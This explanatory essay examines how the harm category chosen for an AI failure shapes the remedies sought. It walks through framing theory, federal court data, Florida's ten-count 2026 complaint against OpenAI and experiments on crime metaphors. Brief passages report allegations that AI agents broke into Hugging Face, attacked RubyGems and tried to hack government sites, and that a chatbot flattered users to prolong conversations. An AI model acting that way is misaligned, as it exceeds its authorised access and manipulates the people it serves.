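# How the choice of harm category shapes the remedies proposed for AI failures

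## How a harm category leads to a remedy

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system harms someone, people usually classify the harm as a kind of wrong they already know. That kind of wrong is the *harm category*. Authors whose books were used without permission to train a chatbot speak of theft. Parents whose child came to harm after long conversations with a chatbot may sue its maker over a defective product, and investors misled about what a company's software can do will allege fraud. The choice of category matters because each one has its own requirements for proof, its own plaintiffs and its own remedies.

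Many AI harms could fit several categories, so someone has to choose one. *Visible to the Court* (Yu, Hutson and colleagues, 2026), a study of US federal court opinions, gives the example of humiliating or sexual images made with AI, which a victim might litigate as harmful conduct, a consumer matter or a breach of data protection. Research on how people choose comes mostly from political science and the sociology of law, and its main ideas are older than the present AI industry.

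### Frames and causal stories

In *Framing* (1993), the communication scholar Robert Entman described framing as selecting some aspects of a situation and making them more noticeable, meaningful or memorable to an audience. He gave frames four functions: defining a problem, diagnosing its cause, making a moral judgment and suggesting a remedy. His example was the Cold War frame in American foreign news, which presented a civil war abroad as the problem, communist rebels as its cause, atheistic aggression as the moral judgment and US support for the other side as the remedy.

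The sentence "AI companies stole artists' work" defines the problem as artists losing something they own. The cause is companies that copied pictures to train image generators. The word "stole" conveys a moral judgment and implies the remedy, which is to return the work or pay for it. Someone who reports that image generators are replacing illustrators describes many of the same events, but now the problem is unemployment, the cause is a cheaper technology, and nobody has clearly done wrong. The remedies that come to mind are retraining or income support. Entman stressed that frames also work by what they omit. The theft sentence omits illustrators whose pictures no company copied but who will lose commissions anyway. Entman also cautioned that a frame's presence in a text does not guarantee that it influences the reader.

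*The powers of problem definition* (Weiss, 1989) argues that, in government, a definition of a problem already contains, at least implicitly, a theory of how to improve the situation. If that is right, defining the problem settles part of the argument about remedies before anyone proposes one.

Deborah Stone's article "Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas" (Political Science Quarterly, 1989) examines the diagnosis of cause, Entman's second function. A causal story explains how a bad condition came about and assigns responsibility for it. The textbook chapter *Developing Causal Stories* sets out her four kinds of cause. An accidental cause is fate or luck, as with a hurricane. An intentional cause is a person or group who knowingly did harm, such as cigarette makers who kept selling after they had evidence of the danger. A mechanical cause is a thing with no will of its own,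 or a person acting like one, that carries out what someone else designed or ordered. An inadvertent cause is a well-meant policy or action with unintended consequences.

Suppose hiring software rejects too many applicants over 40, as the plaintiff alleges in *Mobley v. Workday*, a US lawsuit against a maker of such software. If the result is accidental, a quirk of one year's applicants, nobody owes anything. If it is intentional, because an employer wanted younger staff and used the software as cover, the fitting response is punishment. If it is mechanical, because the software reproduced the pattern in the hiring records its developers trained it on, they should change the software. If it is inadvertent, because the employer bought the software to save time and nobody tested it, the remedy is testing. Much of the evidence could be the same in all four cases, which differ mainly in what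 somebody knew or intended. AI also makes the mechanical and inadvertent cases harder to tell apart, because developers train a system without specifying everything it will do.

*Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula et al., 2026) applies Stone's account to AI policy in US states and observes that it centres on organised parties and named agents, which diffuse harms rarely produce. A gradual decline in the reliability of online information, for example, has thousands of contributors and no obvious culprit, so it is hard to say which category it belongs in.

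### Naming, blaming and claiming

Framing matters once people are talking about a harm, but most harms never get that far. In *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1980) described the steps from injury to dispute. *Naming* is saying to oneself that an experience has been injurious. *Blaming* is attributing the injury to the fault of a person or organisation. *Claiming* is telling that person or organisation about the grievance and asking for a remedy. A dispute begins when they reject the request in whole or in part. In the paper's example, shipyard workers who installed asbestos insulation had for years taken it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after a decade on the job. Asbestosis became a basis for compensation only when they began to see their condition as a problem.

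*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) opens with two American teenagers, Setzer and Adam, whose families blame chatbots for their deaths and have gone to court. In such a case, naming is the family's conclusion that the conversations themselves did harm, blaming is attributing that harm to the chatbot or the company behind it, and claiming is demanding that the company answer for it. The paper's experiments concern blaming. Participants assigned more causality and blame to a human than to an AI even when both had made the same decision. If jurors share this tendency, plaintiffs have reason to talk about the people who built a chatbot, and defendants about the person who used it.

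AI makes naming a harm unusually hard, because people whom software turns down for a job or benefit may never learn that it was involved. Rules requiring notice can help, but they can be withdrawn. Gaikwad and colleagues record that a 2024 US federal memorandum required agencies to tell people about the use of AI, and that its replacement in April 2025 dropped this requirement but kept the government's inventories of AI systems. Felstiner and colleagues held that most injuries never get past these early stages, so the number of lawsuits about a harm is a poor guide to how common it is.

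### The legal vocabulary

A *claim*, or *count*, is a legal ground for suing, and each has a fixed list of things the plaintiff must prove. One lawsuit can contain a dozen claims. The *standard of proof* is how convincing the evidence has to be. In most civil cases the plaintiff must show that the facts are more likely true than not, while a criminal prosecutor must prove them beyond reasonable doubt. Many US states set an intermediate standard, "clear and convincing" evidence, for fraud or punitive damages.

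Who may sue depends on the claim and the court. A plaintiff in a US federal court needs *standing*, which means a concrete injury of their own that is traceable to the defendant and that a court could remedy. Some statutes leave enforcement to a regulator or an attorney general, and others let individuals sue. A duty may not give anyone a right to sue. For example, North Carolina's framework for its own AI systems directs agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but states that it creates no enforceable right.

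The main remedies differ in what they measure and whom they reach:

- *Damages* are money to make up for a loss. A court can add *punitive damages* to punish and deter.
- *Disgorgement* is surrender of what the defendant gained, whatever the victim lost. It matters most when a company profits greatly from a wrong that cost each victim little.
- A *civil penalty* is a fine paid to the state, usually counted per violation.
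- An *injunction* is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. Judges generally reserve it for harm that money would not repair.
- *Abatement* is a court-ordered end to a *public nuisance*, an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public, such as health or safety. The order sometimes includes money for the clean-up.

Under *strict liability*, a defendant pays for the harm it caused even if it was careful. Lawyers also distinguish *before-harm rules*, such as permits and mandatory tests, from *after-harm rules*, which apply once someone is hurt, mostly through lawsuits. After-harm rules can prevent harm too, because a company that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to avoid them. That reason weakens when the company is *judgment-proof*, meaning unable to pay the damages a court could award.

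The following table gives five common categories in rough outline.

| Category | The wrong | Proof needed | Who acts | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | Taking or using another's property | Ownership, and no consent | The owner, or a prosecutor | Return, damages or disgorgement |
| Pollution | Releasing something harmful | A release above the legal limit | An agency, sometimes neighbours | Permit limits, penalties, clean-up |
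| Fraud | Deceiving someone for gain | A knowing falsehood, reliance and loss | The deceived person, or a regulator | Damages, disgorgement or civil penalties |
| Negligence | Causing injury by carelessness | Duty, breach, causation and injury | The injured person | Damages |
| Defective product | Selling an unsafe product | A defect that caused injury | The injured person | Damages |

Pollution stands apart. A permit binds a factory before anyone falls ill, whereas the other categories mostly wait for a victim.

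One AI system can fall under several of these headings or under none. In their February 2026 article *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey discuss treating AI as a product, with liability for defective design and failure to warn, or as a service, with liability for negligence. They also discuss immunity, by analogy to Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act, which shields online services from liability for what their users post. They argue that no single choice will work for all AI and that the rule should vary with the application and the type of harm. They are less worried than many scholars about the opacity of AI systems, because a plaintiff can show that a design was defective, or that a company behaved unreasonably, without reconstructing how the software reached its output.

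### Persuasion and legal rules

A category could affect a remedy through persuasion, by changing what people want. A voter who hears AI harm described as pollution may think of permits, and one who hears it described as theft may think of compensation. Legislators, jurors, and injured people deciding what to ask for are open to the same influence. Its strength is an empirical question, which researchers test by varying how a problem is worded.

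The other route is through legal rules, since a claim permits some remedies and excludes others, whatever the victim wants. Felstiner and colleagues observed that the choice of a court, an agency or a mediator determines which facts are relevant, who takes part and what remedies are available. Some victims of a defective product may want the manufacturer to change how it makes the product. Courts, they wrote, award only money for unintentional wrongs of this kind, so a wish for everyone's safety ends as payments to individuals. Lawyers encourage victims to seek money because their fees come out of it. Money is close to the only remedy for ordinary negligence and product claims, although a settlement can include design changes and a public nuisance claim can lead to abatement.

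A harm category can shape remedies through persuasion or through legal rules, and the two routes lead to different predictions. If persuasion matters, relabelling a harm should shift opinion even among people who aren't considering a lawsuit. If legal rules matter, two plaintiffs who want the same remedy should get different ones because they sued on different claims. The routes can also combine when legislators persuaded by a frame write it into a statute, which then binds people who never found the frame persuasive.

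Lawyers may also choose a harm category for the remedy it offers. Yu and colleagues report that plaintiffs in AI cases often plead several legal theories at once, to survive early attempts to dismiss the case or to reach different remedies. Plaintiffs also tend to challenge what a company did early on, such as collecting data or making marketing claims, even when the harm came later. Existing law offers clearer grounds for those claims, or statutory damages, which are set by statute and don't require proof of the size of the loss. Legal rules affect the choice of category mainly by limiting which claims are available.

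### How analogies enter AI policymaking

Matthijs Maas's *AI is Like…*, from the Institute for Law & AI, surveys the use of analogies in technology policy. It lists 55 analogies for AI, including the brain, the black box, the weapon and the "societal pollutant", and notes what each tends to bring to policymakers' attention. Policymakers who think of AI as a weapon worry about proliferation and terrorism, while those who think of it as a substitute for labour turn to retraining and compensation.

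Maas argued that analogies have an influence at five stages: when people invent a technology, when academics study its effects, when an issue reaches the policy agenda, when officials debate what to do, and when legislators and judges apply the law. At the first stage, for example, engineers who thought of the electric car as a "computer on wheels" reportedly kept believing in it after General Motors cancelled its EV1 model. At the debating stage, his main AI example is the word "product". Officials who regard AI as a product turn to product safety rules, which do not address risks that arise during development. These rules are also poorly suited to damage to fundamental rights that is hard to describe as harm to a consumer.

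In court, the choice of analogy can decide the harm category. Artists who sued the makers of image generators called the generators "sophisticated collage tools" that store compressed copies of the training pictures. Critics replied that the models store no such copies and compared them instead to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a painting. If a judge accepts the collage analogy, the case looks like copying. If the judge accepts the inspector analogy, training either falls outside copyright or counts as fair use, which is lawful use without permission. Chatbots raise a similar problem under Section 230. A chatbot that resembles a search engine might share some of its protection from liability, but if the chatbot counts as the creator of its own content, its company would be liable for what it produces.

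Maas shows convincingly that advocates fight over analogies and that the result can matter a great deal. But his survey gathers cases that other scholars have described, and it cannot establish how often money or politics would have produced the same outcome without the analogy. He does not claim that analogies are decisive, and cites an experiment on metaphors for crime in which most participants favoured law-and-order responses whichever metaphor they read. He advises asking what each analogy hides and being slow to write one into a statute. US export controls of the 1990s on "high-performance computers" went wrong because their thresholds treated a fast-moving technology as static.

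Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) are harsher in *The Digital Gorilla*. They call the habit an "analogy trap", in which officials treat AI as a product, a platform or infrastructure, each with its own rules, and end up with overlapping, contradictory regimes. Scrutiny often comes only after developers have settled a system's design. They propose treating some advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. Their diagnosis seems fair, but their proposal is also an analogy, modelled on how policy treats states and firms, and would presumably obscure some things too.

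### Which AI harms US federal courts recognise

The July 2026 study by Yu and colleagues is the best available evidence on the legal route for AI. They searched the US government's public archive of federal court opinions and found 727 that mentioned artificial intelligence in the first ten pages. AI was central to the dispute in 559 of these, which date from 2006 to 2026. The researchers developed the categories by hand on small batches, had a language model classify the rest, and checked a sample of its classifications, finding close agreement.

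The largest group, 217 opinions, concerned the use of AI in litigation, such as filings that a party had generated with a chatbot. Another 135 concerned intellectual property, 86 consumer protection, 43 data protection, 38 harmful conduct (mainly negligence and similar wrongs), 22 discrimination and fairness, and 18 anti-competitive behaviour.

Yu and colleagues then compared these opinions with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of AI going wrong. The database held 261 incidents under "AI system safety, failures, and limitations" and 84 under disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale, and neither group had a clear counterpart among the court categories. Discrimination and unequal performance accounted for 147 incidents, compared with the 22 opinions. Intellectual property had more opinions than incidents, with only two incidents in the nearest equivalent database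 category. Yu and colleagues conclude that outcomes in federal court depend more on which harms existing statutes recognise than on where AI does harm.

That conclusion is probably right, but the numbers support it less firmly than they appear to. The database sorts events by type of harm and technology, while lawyers sort them by legal claim, so a safety failure that injured someone could well appear in court as a negligence claim. A single researcher matched the two sets of labels. The study also leaves out state courts, where many injury suits begin, and cases that settled without a written opinion.

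Some legal barriers to a remedy do not depend on how harms are counted. Under the US Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, a plaintiff must prove discriminatory intent, which is very hard when an opaque system made the decision. Section 230 can end a case before a judge considers the harm. In *Force v. Facebook*, a federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred claims over the algorithmic recommendation of content linked to terrorist attacks, so it never decided whether the recommendations had contributed to the harm.

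The most important barrier to lawsuits over the largest AI risks is that someone must have been injured. Yu and colleagues started from an existing list of AI policy problems and found no litigation under its heading "safety and certification". Negligence claims typically require harm that has already happened, not just a risk of it. A near miss injures nobody, so it is unlikely to give anyone standing to sue, however bad the outcome would have been.

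## Florida's ten claims against one chatbot

On 1 June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a state court in Highlands County. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) contains ten counts, each of which begins by repeating the same 171 paragraphs of alleged fact. The legal label changes from count to count while the alleged events stay the same, which makes the case unusually useful for studying harm categories.

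By early December 2026, no judge or jury had decided whether the events happened as Florida alleges. News outlets had reported one ruling, about which court should hear the case.

The state alleges that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as reliable and safe for teenagers while knowing it was neither. Its examples include Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with the chatbot, and Sam Nelson, a Texas teenager who died after ChatGPT allegedly told him he could safely combine two drugs. The state also cites the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, where a student who had allegedly asked ChatGPT about guns and busy times on campus killed two people and injured six. Other paragraphs of the complaint concern flattery that keeps people talking, studies linking heavy use to weaker critical thinking, and the collection of children's data. Another 31 paragraphs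 concern Altman's career and honesty.

One allegation shows especially well how the category assigned to a harm changes what counts as the wrong. Florida alleges that in early 2024 OpenAI learned of a coming Google release and moved the launch of its own model, GPT-4o, to the day before. The state says OpenAI then tested GPT-4o for one week when it needed months, and that Altman overruled safety staff who wanted more time.

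### Unfair, unconscionable and deceptive practices

Counts I to IV rest on the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, a consumer protection statute that the attorney general enforces. Under Count I, the state must show that a practice offends public policy and is "immoral, unethical, oppressive, unscrupulous or substantially injurious to consumers". Florida also sets out to show that the injury was substantial, the benefits did not outweigh it, and consumers could not reasonably have avoided it. The complaint lists ten such practices, including the lack of age verification, features that encourage compulsive use, and selling the product without adequate safety testing. On this theory, the GPT-4o launch was wrong because it exposed people to a danger they could not see, regardless of what OpenAI had told them about it.

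In Count II, Florida calls nearly the same ten practices unconscionable, a term from contract law. The state must prove both that consumers had no meaningful choice and that the terms unreasonably favoured OpenAI. For the first, it alleges that OpenAI offers its terms on a take-it-or-leave-it basis and that children cannot bargain over them. For the second, it alleges that OpenAI misleads people about safety and has not built adequate protections. Those allegations concern the advertising and the product and have little to do with the contract terms, so this looks like the weakest of the four consumer counts.

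Count III, on deception, turns from what ChatGPT did to what OpenAI told the public. Florida must prove that a statement, omission or practice was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, to that consumer's detriment. The GPT-4o allegation matters here because OpenAI told the public that ChatGPT is adequately tested. Florida also treats the chatbot's use of "I" and its emotional language as a false claim to have human characteristics. OpenAI could answer much of this count by being candid, because prominent warnings would make deception harder to prove even if the chatbot itself did not change.

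Count IV concerns the data of children under 13. The federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires online services to notify parents and obtain their verifiable consent before collecting it. Florida alleges that OpenAI knows young children use ChatGPT, begins collecting what they type before they have an account, and never obtains that consent. Florida treats this conduct as an unfair practice under the state statute, a claim that doesn't require proof that anyone died or believed an advertisement.

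All four counts request damages, restitution, disgorgement, an injunction and civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. Under the state statute, a violation is wilful even if the company only should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive, which makes wilfulness easier to prove. Florida could collect the penalties without measuring anyone's loss. The total would depend on what a judge counts as a violation, which the complaint does not specify. The complaint alleges that tens of thousands of Floridians under 13 use ChatGPT. If each child counted as one violation, every 10,000 children would expose OpenAI to penalties of up to $100 million. That is about 0.01 per cent of the company's value, which Florida says investors put at $850 billion.

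### Negligence and gross negligence

Count V alleges negligence, so Florida must prove that OpenAI owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused injury. The state alleges that OpenAI breached the duty by failing to design a safe product, test it adequately and warn of its risks. Under this count, the one-week test of GPT-4o counts as alleged carelessness, and the state must connect it to particular injuries.

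That is difficult when a person chose to commit the violence. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a separate private lawsuit over the Florida State shooting. It argues that it had no way of knowing the gunman's plans and no duty to give a warning that might have stopped him, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Both arguments address central elements of a negligence claim, but neither would help OpenAI much against Count IV.

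Florida also has to explain what the state lost. Families of the dead can bring their own claims, and some have. The complaint refers to damages the state and its citizens suffered and to severe economic costs, but puts no figure on either.

Count VI alleges gross negligence, which also requires conscious disregard for the life, safety or rights of others. The complaint therefore stresses Altman's personal role and the warnings of OpenAI's own scientists, alleging that he heard the objections to GPT-4o and went ahead. Both negligence counts request damages but not an injunction, and Count VI also reserves the right to seek punitive damages. If Florida won on these counts alone, OpenAI would owe money but could leave ChatGPT unchanged.

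### A product with a defect

Counts VII and VIII rely on strict liability, so Florida need not prove carelessness but must establish that ChatGPT is a product. The complaint asserts this in one sentence without arguing for it. Yet Count IV depends on OpenAI operating an "online service", because that is what the children's privacy law covers, and another passage refers to "the services of their ChatGPT product". The label hardly matters under the consumer statute, which covers both goods and services, but a judge who regarded ChatGPT as a service could reject the product counts.

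Courts use several tests for defective design, and Florida pleads three. It alleges that ChatGPT is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, that its risks outweigh its benefits, and that OpenAI could reasonably have adopted a safer alternative. The last allegation is the least developed. Florida suggests a chatbot without the harmful features, and says that OpenAI could have tested more and kept its safety teams. But more testing is not itself an alternative design, and it might have led to the same one. In Count VIII, Florida alleges that OpenAI never warned users that ChatGPT might volunteer suggestions about self-harm or violence, or that it could cause addiction and cognitive decline in teenagers. Florida requests damages on both the design and warning counts, and reserves the right to seek punitive damages.

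Florida counts human extinction among the risks that it says outweigh ChatGPT's benefits. Paragraph 268 of the complaint alleges that OpenAI and Altman knew of ChatGPT's potential for harm, including, "according to them", the extinction of humanity, and released it anyway. As evidence, the complaint earlier cites a 2015 blog post in which Altman wrote that a superhuman machine intelligence might wipe people out while pursuing some other goal, and an interview that year in which he said that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world". It also cites OpenAI's later announcement of a team to work on AI that could disempower or even extinguish humanity. People usually use such remarks to argue for caution, but Florida uses them as a manufacturer's admission that its product is dangerous.

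The three statements are weak evidence about ChatGPT because they concerned future systems more powerful than a consumer chatbot, and Altman made two of them years before ChatGPT existed. Florida's lawyers seem to have recognized this, because the complaint's next paragraph begins "More immediately" and turns to deaths and teenagers' mental health. The remedy is an even worse fit, because Florida seeks damages in Count VII for injuries that a defect has caused, and a risk of extinction has caused none that a jury could value in money. Paragraph 268 might persuade a jury that the design was unreasonable or that OpenAI deserves punishment, but Florida requests no order in this count that would reduce the risk.

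### Fraudulent misrepresentation

Count IX is the narrowest claim, concerning mainly one advertising message, "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default", and one group of victims, Florida minors. It does not involve the university shooting or the deaths of adults. Florida must show that the statement was false, that it mattered to consumers, and that they relied on it and were harmed as a result. Actual reliance is harder to prove than that a statement was likely to mislead, which is enough for Count III.

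Fraud also normally requires a knowing falsehood. Florida pleads that OpenAI "has known, or should have known" that ChatGPT was unsafe for teenagers, but "should have known" describes carelessness. The dispute over GPT-4o would help the fraud claim mainly as evidence of what OpenAI knew.

This is the only count that leaves Altman out, which is surprising after 31 paragraphs about his alleged dishonesty. The complaint doesn't explain why, but a likely reason is that he told most of the lies it attributes to him to board members and colleagues, and Florida's teenagers could not have relied on those. The count requests damages but, unlike the product counts, does not reserve the right to seek punitive damages.

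### Public nuisance

Count X alleges a public nuisance, which Florida defines as any annoyance to the community or harm to public health. It relies only on the conduct described in Counts I to IX. Consumer law protects people who buy or use something, but this claim covers harm to the public, including Florida State students who may never have opened ChatGPT. The state must show that OpenAI interfered unreasonably with the public's rights. Under this claim, the GPT-4o launch would count as a danger to whole communities.

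Florida requests money and an injunction to abate the nuisance and "halt the threat of future harm". Courts have long disagreed about how far nuisance law applies to harm caused by products on sale.

The relief that Florida requests within each count varies as follows.

| Remedy | Consumer counts (I–IV) | Negligence (V) | Gross negligence and product counts (VI–VIII) | Fraud (IX) | Public nuisance (X) |
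|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damages | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | "Monetary relief" |
| Punitive damages | No | No | Right reserved | No | No |
| Civil penalties | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Disgorgement and restitution | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Injunction | Yes | No | No | No | Yes, for abatement |

### What Florida asked the court to order

Florida's complaint ends with a ten-item *prayer for relief*, the list of what a plaintiff wants the court to do. The state seeks civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, lawyers' fees, and all available damages, including treble and punitive damages. In three items, it seeks permanent injunctions, including one against the practices that violate the consumer and nuisance statutes and one against misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks or failing to warn of them.

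The injunction on children's data is far more detailed. Before collecting data from anyone under 13, OpenAI would have to give written notice of its practices and obtain verifiable parental consent. It would also have to let parents review the data it holds and refuse further use, stop requiring more information than a child needs to provide to use ChatGPT, and keep the data secure. These conditions follow the federal privacy law almost item by item. The list has no comparable terms for suicide or violence, such as a required safety test, crisis alert or outside auditor. This suggests that a plaintiff can request a precise order where legislators have already written a precise rule, but must otherwise rely on general prohibitions.

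### OpenAI's response and the September motion

OpenAI moved the case to federal court in Fort Pierce, where it came before Judge Aileen Cannon (Breckenridge, 2026). It argued that the children's privacy count gave the court federal jurisdiction. Florida's lawyers had prepared for this by disclaiming any federal claim in the complaint and citing federal statutes only as evidence of public policy and standards.

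In September the judge sent the case back to state court, ruling that the federal court lacked jurisdiction over state consumer claims based on a violation of federal law (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026). The judge also rejected "complete preemption", the doctrine that a federal statute can displace state claims entirely. The judge did not address whether OpenAI had done anything wrong.

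On 28 September the attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked the state court for a temporary injunction that went much further than the relief requested in June. Stan (2026) reported in *Stop calling it safe* that Florida wants to stop OpenAI from developing new AI models without independent safety guardrails and to keep minors in the state off ChatGPT. Florida also wants to limit the chatbot's human-like manner and its tendency to prolong conversations.

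The evidence had changed too. The motion cites incidents in which OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, allegedly broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, attacked the coding service RubyGems and tried to hack US government websites. Walker and Lotz (2026) added in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents of problematic behaviour by AI models. Most of those investigated so far were not known to have caused real-world harm, so they offer weak support for a damages claim but matter more to a request for an injunction, which is meant to prevent harm.

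Florida again used the developers' own words, this time to justify a remedy. It argued in its motion that OpenAI had publicly endorsed such limits and that the company's leaders had "asked the government to tie them to the mast". Uthmeier said Altman could join the request if he meant what he had said about slowing down.

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told Walker and Lotz that safe development "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves". He added that OpenAI was committed to working with Florida and other states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". His argument for industry-wide policies has some merit, since an injunction against OpenAI would not restrict its competitors. News outlets had reported no ruling on the motion by early December.

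### Whether the remedy came first

A plaintiff may choose a harm category because it provides the remedy the plaintiff wants, rather than because it fits the facts. Uthmeier's public remarks are consistent with that. The Week's *Florida sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT harms kids* quotes him as saying, "We're going to make them pay for hurting our kids." In PYMNTS's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman as Criminal Probe Continues*, he spoke of the company "opening up their checkbook" and changing its program.

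Count X is the best evidence in the complaint for this view. It rests entirely on conduct that the other nine counts already cover, so the facts alone cannot explain why Florida included it. It adds the public as victim and abatement as a remedy. Count IV also looks chosen for its consequences. Florida's lawyers cited the state's authority to enforce the federal children's privacy act but wrote that they were not using it. They instead called the same conduct an unfair practice under Florida law, which made the $10,000 state penalty available and, as it turned out, kept the case in state court.

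Counts I and II contain nearly identical lists, apparently so that one count may survive if a judge rejects the other's label, since both lead to the same remedies. Yu and colleagues also saw this tactic in other AI cases. A private law firm, Keller Postman, signed the complaint too, and it would have its own reason to seek money if it were paid out of the award. The complaint does not state how Florida pays the firm, so this is weak evidence.

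Other features of the complaint are hard to explain as a search for remedies. Fraud is among the hardest claims to prove, and Count IX requests only damages, which Florida could get more easily through the consumer counts. The state also wanted to hold Altman personally liable, yet left him out of the fraud count. The best explanation is that its lawyers thought they could not prove fraud against him. The state may have emphasized consumer law as much because the office has authority to enforce that statute as because of the penalties in it. Uthmeier also went beyond civil remedies. His office had already opened a criminal investigation in April, which it announced in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, and its demands for documents included material on the same university shooting. The office pursued nearly every available category at once,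 so it did little choosing among them.

The complaint doesn't show whether Florida chose the harm categories or the remedies first. It best fits a modest version of the argument, in which the facts and the office's powers determined which categories were available, and the remedies Florida wanted probably explain why it added public nuisance and recast a federal privacy rule as a state claim.

The September motion is a stronger example of a remedy that goes beyond its harm category. Florida's consumer statute governs "trade or commerce", which it defines as advertising, offering, providing or distributing goods and services. Training a model is not obviously any of these, and the June complaint is almost entirely about a chatbot already on the market. To stop OpenAI from building new models, Florida will probably have to persuade the court that development itself is an unfair practice or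 a public nuisance.

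## Does wording change the remedy people want?

If a harm category works through persuasion, people should ask for different remedies when the same harm is described in different words. Psychologists have tested this for more than a decade, first with stories about crime and household accidents and more recently about AI. They usually give randomly chosen groups the same story with a few words changed, then compare what the groups want done or whom they blame.

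### Crime as a beast or a virus

The best known of these experiments, which Maas cited, tested metaphors for crime. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) first asked 28 people what a city should do about a literal virus or a literal wild beast. Everyone asked about the virus wanted to find its source and stop it spreading. Everyone asked about the beast wanted to catch it and then kill or cage it. Thibodeau and Boroditsky expected readers to carry these ideas over to crime.

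In one experiment, 485 students read a short report on rising crime in an invented city, Addison. Half read that crime was a beast preying on the city and half read that it was a virus infecting the city, but the crime figures were identical. When the students were asked what Addison should do, 74% of the "beast" readers proposed enforcement, such as more police or harsher sentences, compared with 56% of the "virus" readers. The others mostly proposed reform, such as better schools or less poverty. Only 15 students said the metaphor had influenced them, and most cited the crime figures.

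In a follow-up with 253 online participants, the two reports differed only in whether they called crime a "beast" or a "virus". Enforcement was proposed by 71% of those who read "beast" and 54% of those who read "virus". Eighteen participants named the metaphor as an influence on their answer. Thibodeau and Boroditsky also asked what police officers in Addison were for, because police can prevent crime as well as punish it. When they used those answers to reclassify people who had only asked for more police, the figures fell to 59% and 37%, and the gap widened from 17 points to 22.

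The effect had limits. Participants gave the same answers in both groups when they only supplied a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report without the metaphor. The metaphor also made no difference when it came in the last sentence instead of the first. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that an early metaphor shapes how readers interpret what follows. Republicans seemed unaffected. Their answers matched the metaphor they had read 49% of the time, about the rate expected by chance, compared with 63% among Democrats and independents.

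### The disputed neighbourhood watch

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, pointed out that the original experiments had no neutral version of the report and did not record participants' views beforehand. The report also contained other phrases, such as "defense systems have weakened", that could reinforce either metaphor. They ran four experiments, one with 253 people in the Netherlands and three in the United States with 259, 252 and 1,026, adding a version that called crime a "problem" and versions without the supporting phrases.

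Participants ranked five policies: street patrols, longer prison sentences, education reform, economic aid and jobs, and neighbourhood watch programmes with community outreach. Steen and colleagues scored each person from 0 to 2 by how many of their top two choices were enforcement policies. In the largest experiment, the average score was 1.05 for "beast", 1.09 for "virus" and 1.10 for "problem". None of the four experiments showed an effect of the metaphor.

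Reading about crime changed people's opinions, whichever version they read. In the two experiments that asked for opinions beforehand, the average score rose from 1.16 to 1.44 in the Netherlands and from 0.75 to 1.15 in the United States.

A year later, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* and traced the disagreement to how neighbourhood watch was classified. Steen and colleagues had followed the older classification and counted it as enforcement. On a scale from 0 (pure reform) to 100 (pure enforcement), 35 people rated neighbourhood watch at 58.7 in 2011, and 242 people rated it at 36.7 in 2014. Ratings of the other four policies barely changed. Thibodeau and Boroditsky suggested that the end of the economic crisis and the news about race and policing in 2013 and 2014 might have changed opinions of such programmes.

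Thibodeau and Boroditsky combined part of the largest Steen experiment with a new experiment, 876 people in all, and classified the answers both ways. They also ran a test with only two options, patrols and education reform. The table shows the share of each group that chose enforcement or, in the two investigation tasks, wanted to look into police or prisons.

| Experiment | People | "Beast" | "Virus" | Gap in points |
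|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011, several metaphorical phrases | 485 | 74% | 56% | 18 |
| 2011, one word changed | 253 | 71% | 54% | 17 |
| 2011, choosing a topic to investigate | 178 | 40% | 22% | 18 |
| 2011, same task, metaphor at the end | 172 | 31% | 36% | −5 |
| 2014 data, neighbourhood watch as enforcement | 876 | 54% | 61% | −7 |
| Same 2014 data, neighbourhood watch as reform | 876 | 34% | 30% | 4 |
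| 2015 paper, patrols or education only | 521 | 61% | 53% | 8 |

Reclassifying one policy reversed the result, but the 4-point gap is weak evidence. Based on the published counts, a difference that size would arise by chance about one time in six. It became barely statistically significant in a model that also controlled for age, sex and politics. Neighbourhood watch was the only policy whose popularity clearly differed between the groups, favoured by 32% of "virus" readers and 20% of "beast" readers. Economic aid, which people rated as even more reform-oriented than neighbourhood watch, was slightly more popular among "beast" readers.

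The two-option test is more convincing because it left out the ambiguous policy. The metaphor probably has an effect, but of perhaps 4 to 8 points rather than the 17 or 18 found in the early experiments. In 2011, Thibodeau and Boroditsky reported that the metaphor made about twice as much difference as political party. But in the two-option test, 71% of Republicans and 49% of Democrats chose patrols, a gap almost three times the one between the metaphors.

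Researchers who study AI policy could make the same classification mistake. Some people who ask for compulsory audits of AI companies may think of them as punishment, and others as ordinary quality control.

### Who toppled the candle

Grammar can also affect how much blame people assign. In *How much for a transitive?*, Fausey and Boroditsky (2010) had people read about accidents and judge how much those involved were to blame and how much they should pay for the damage. In one story, Mrs Smith reaches for a napkin, a candle falls and the tablecloth catches fire. One version says "she toppled the candle" and the other "the candle toppled". Readers could work out from either version that she had caused the fire, yet those who read "she toppled the candle" blamed her more and thought she should pay more.

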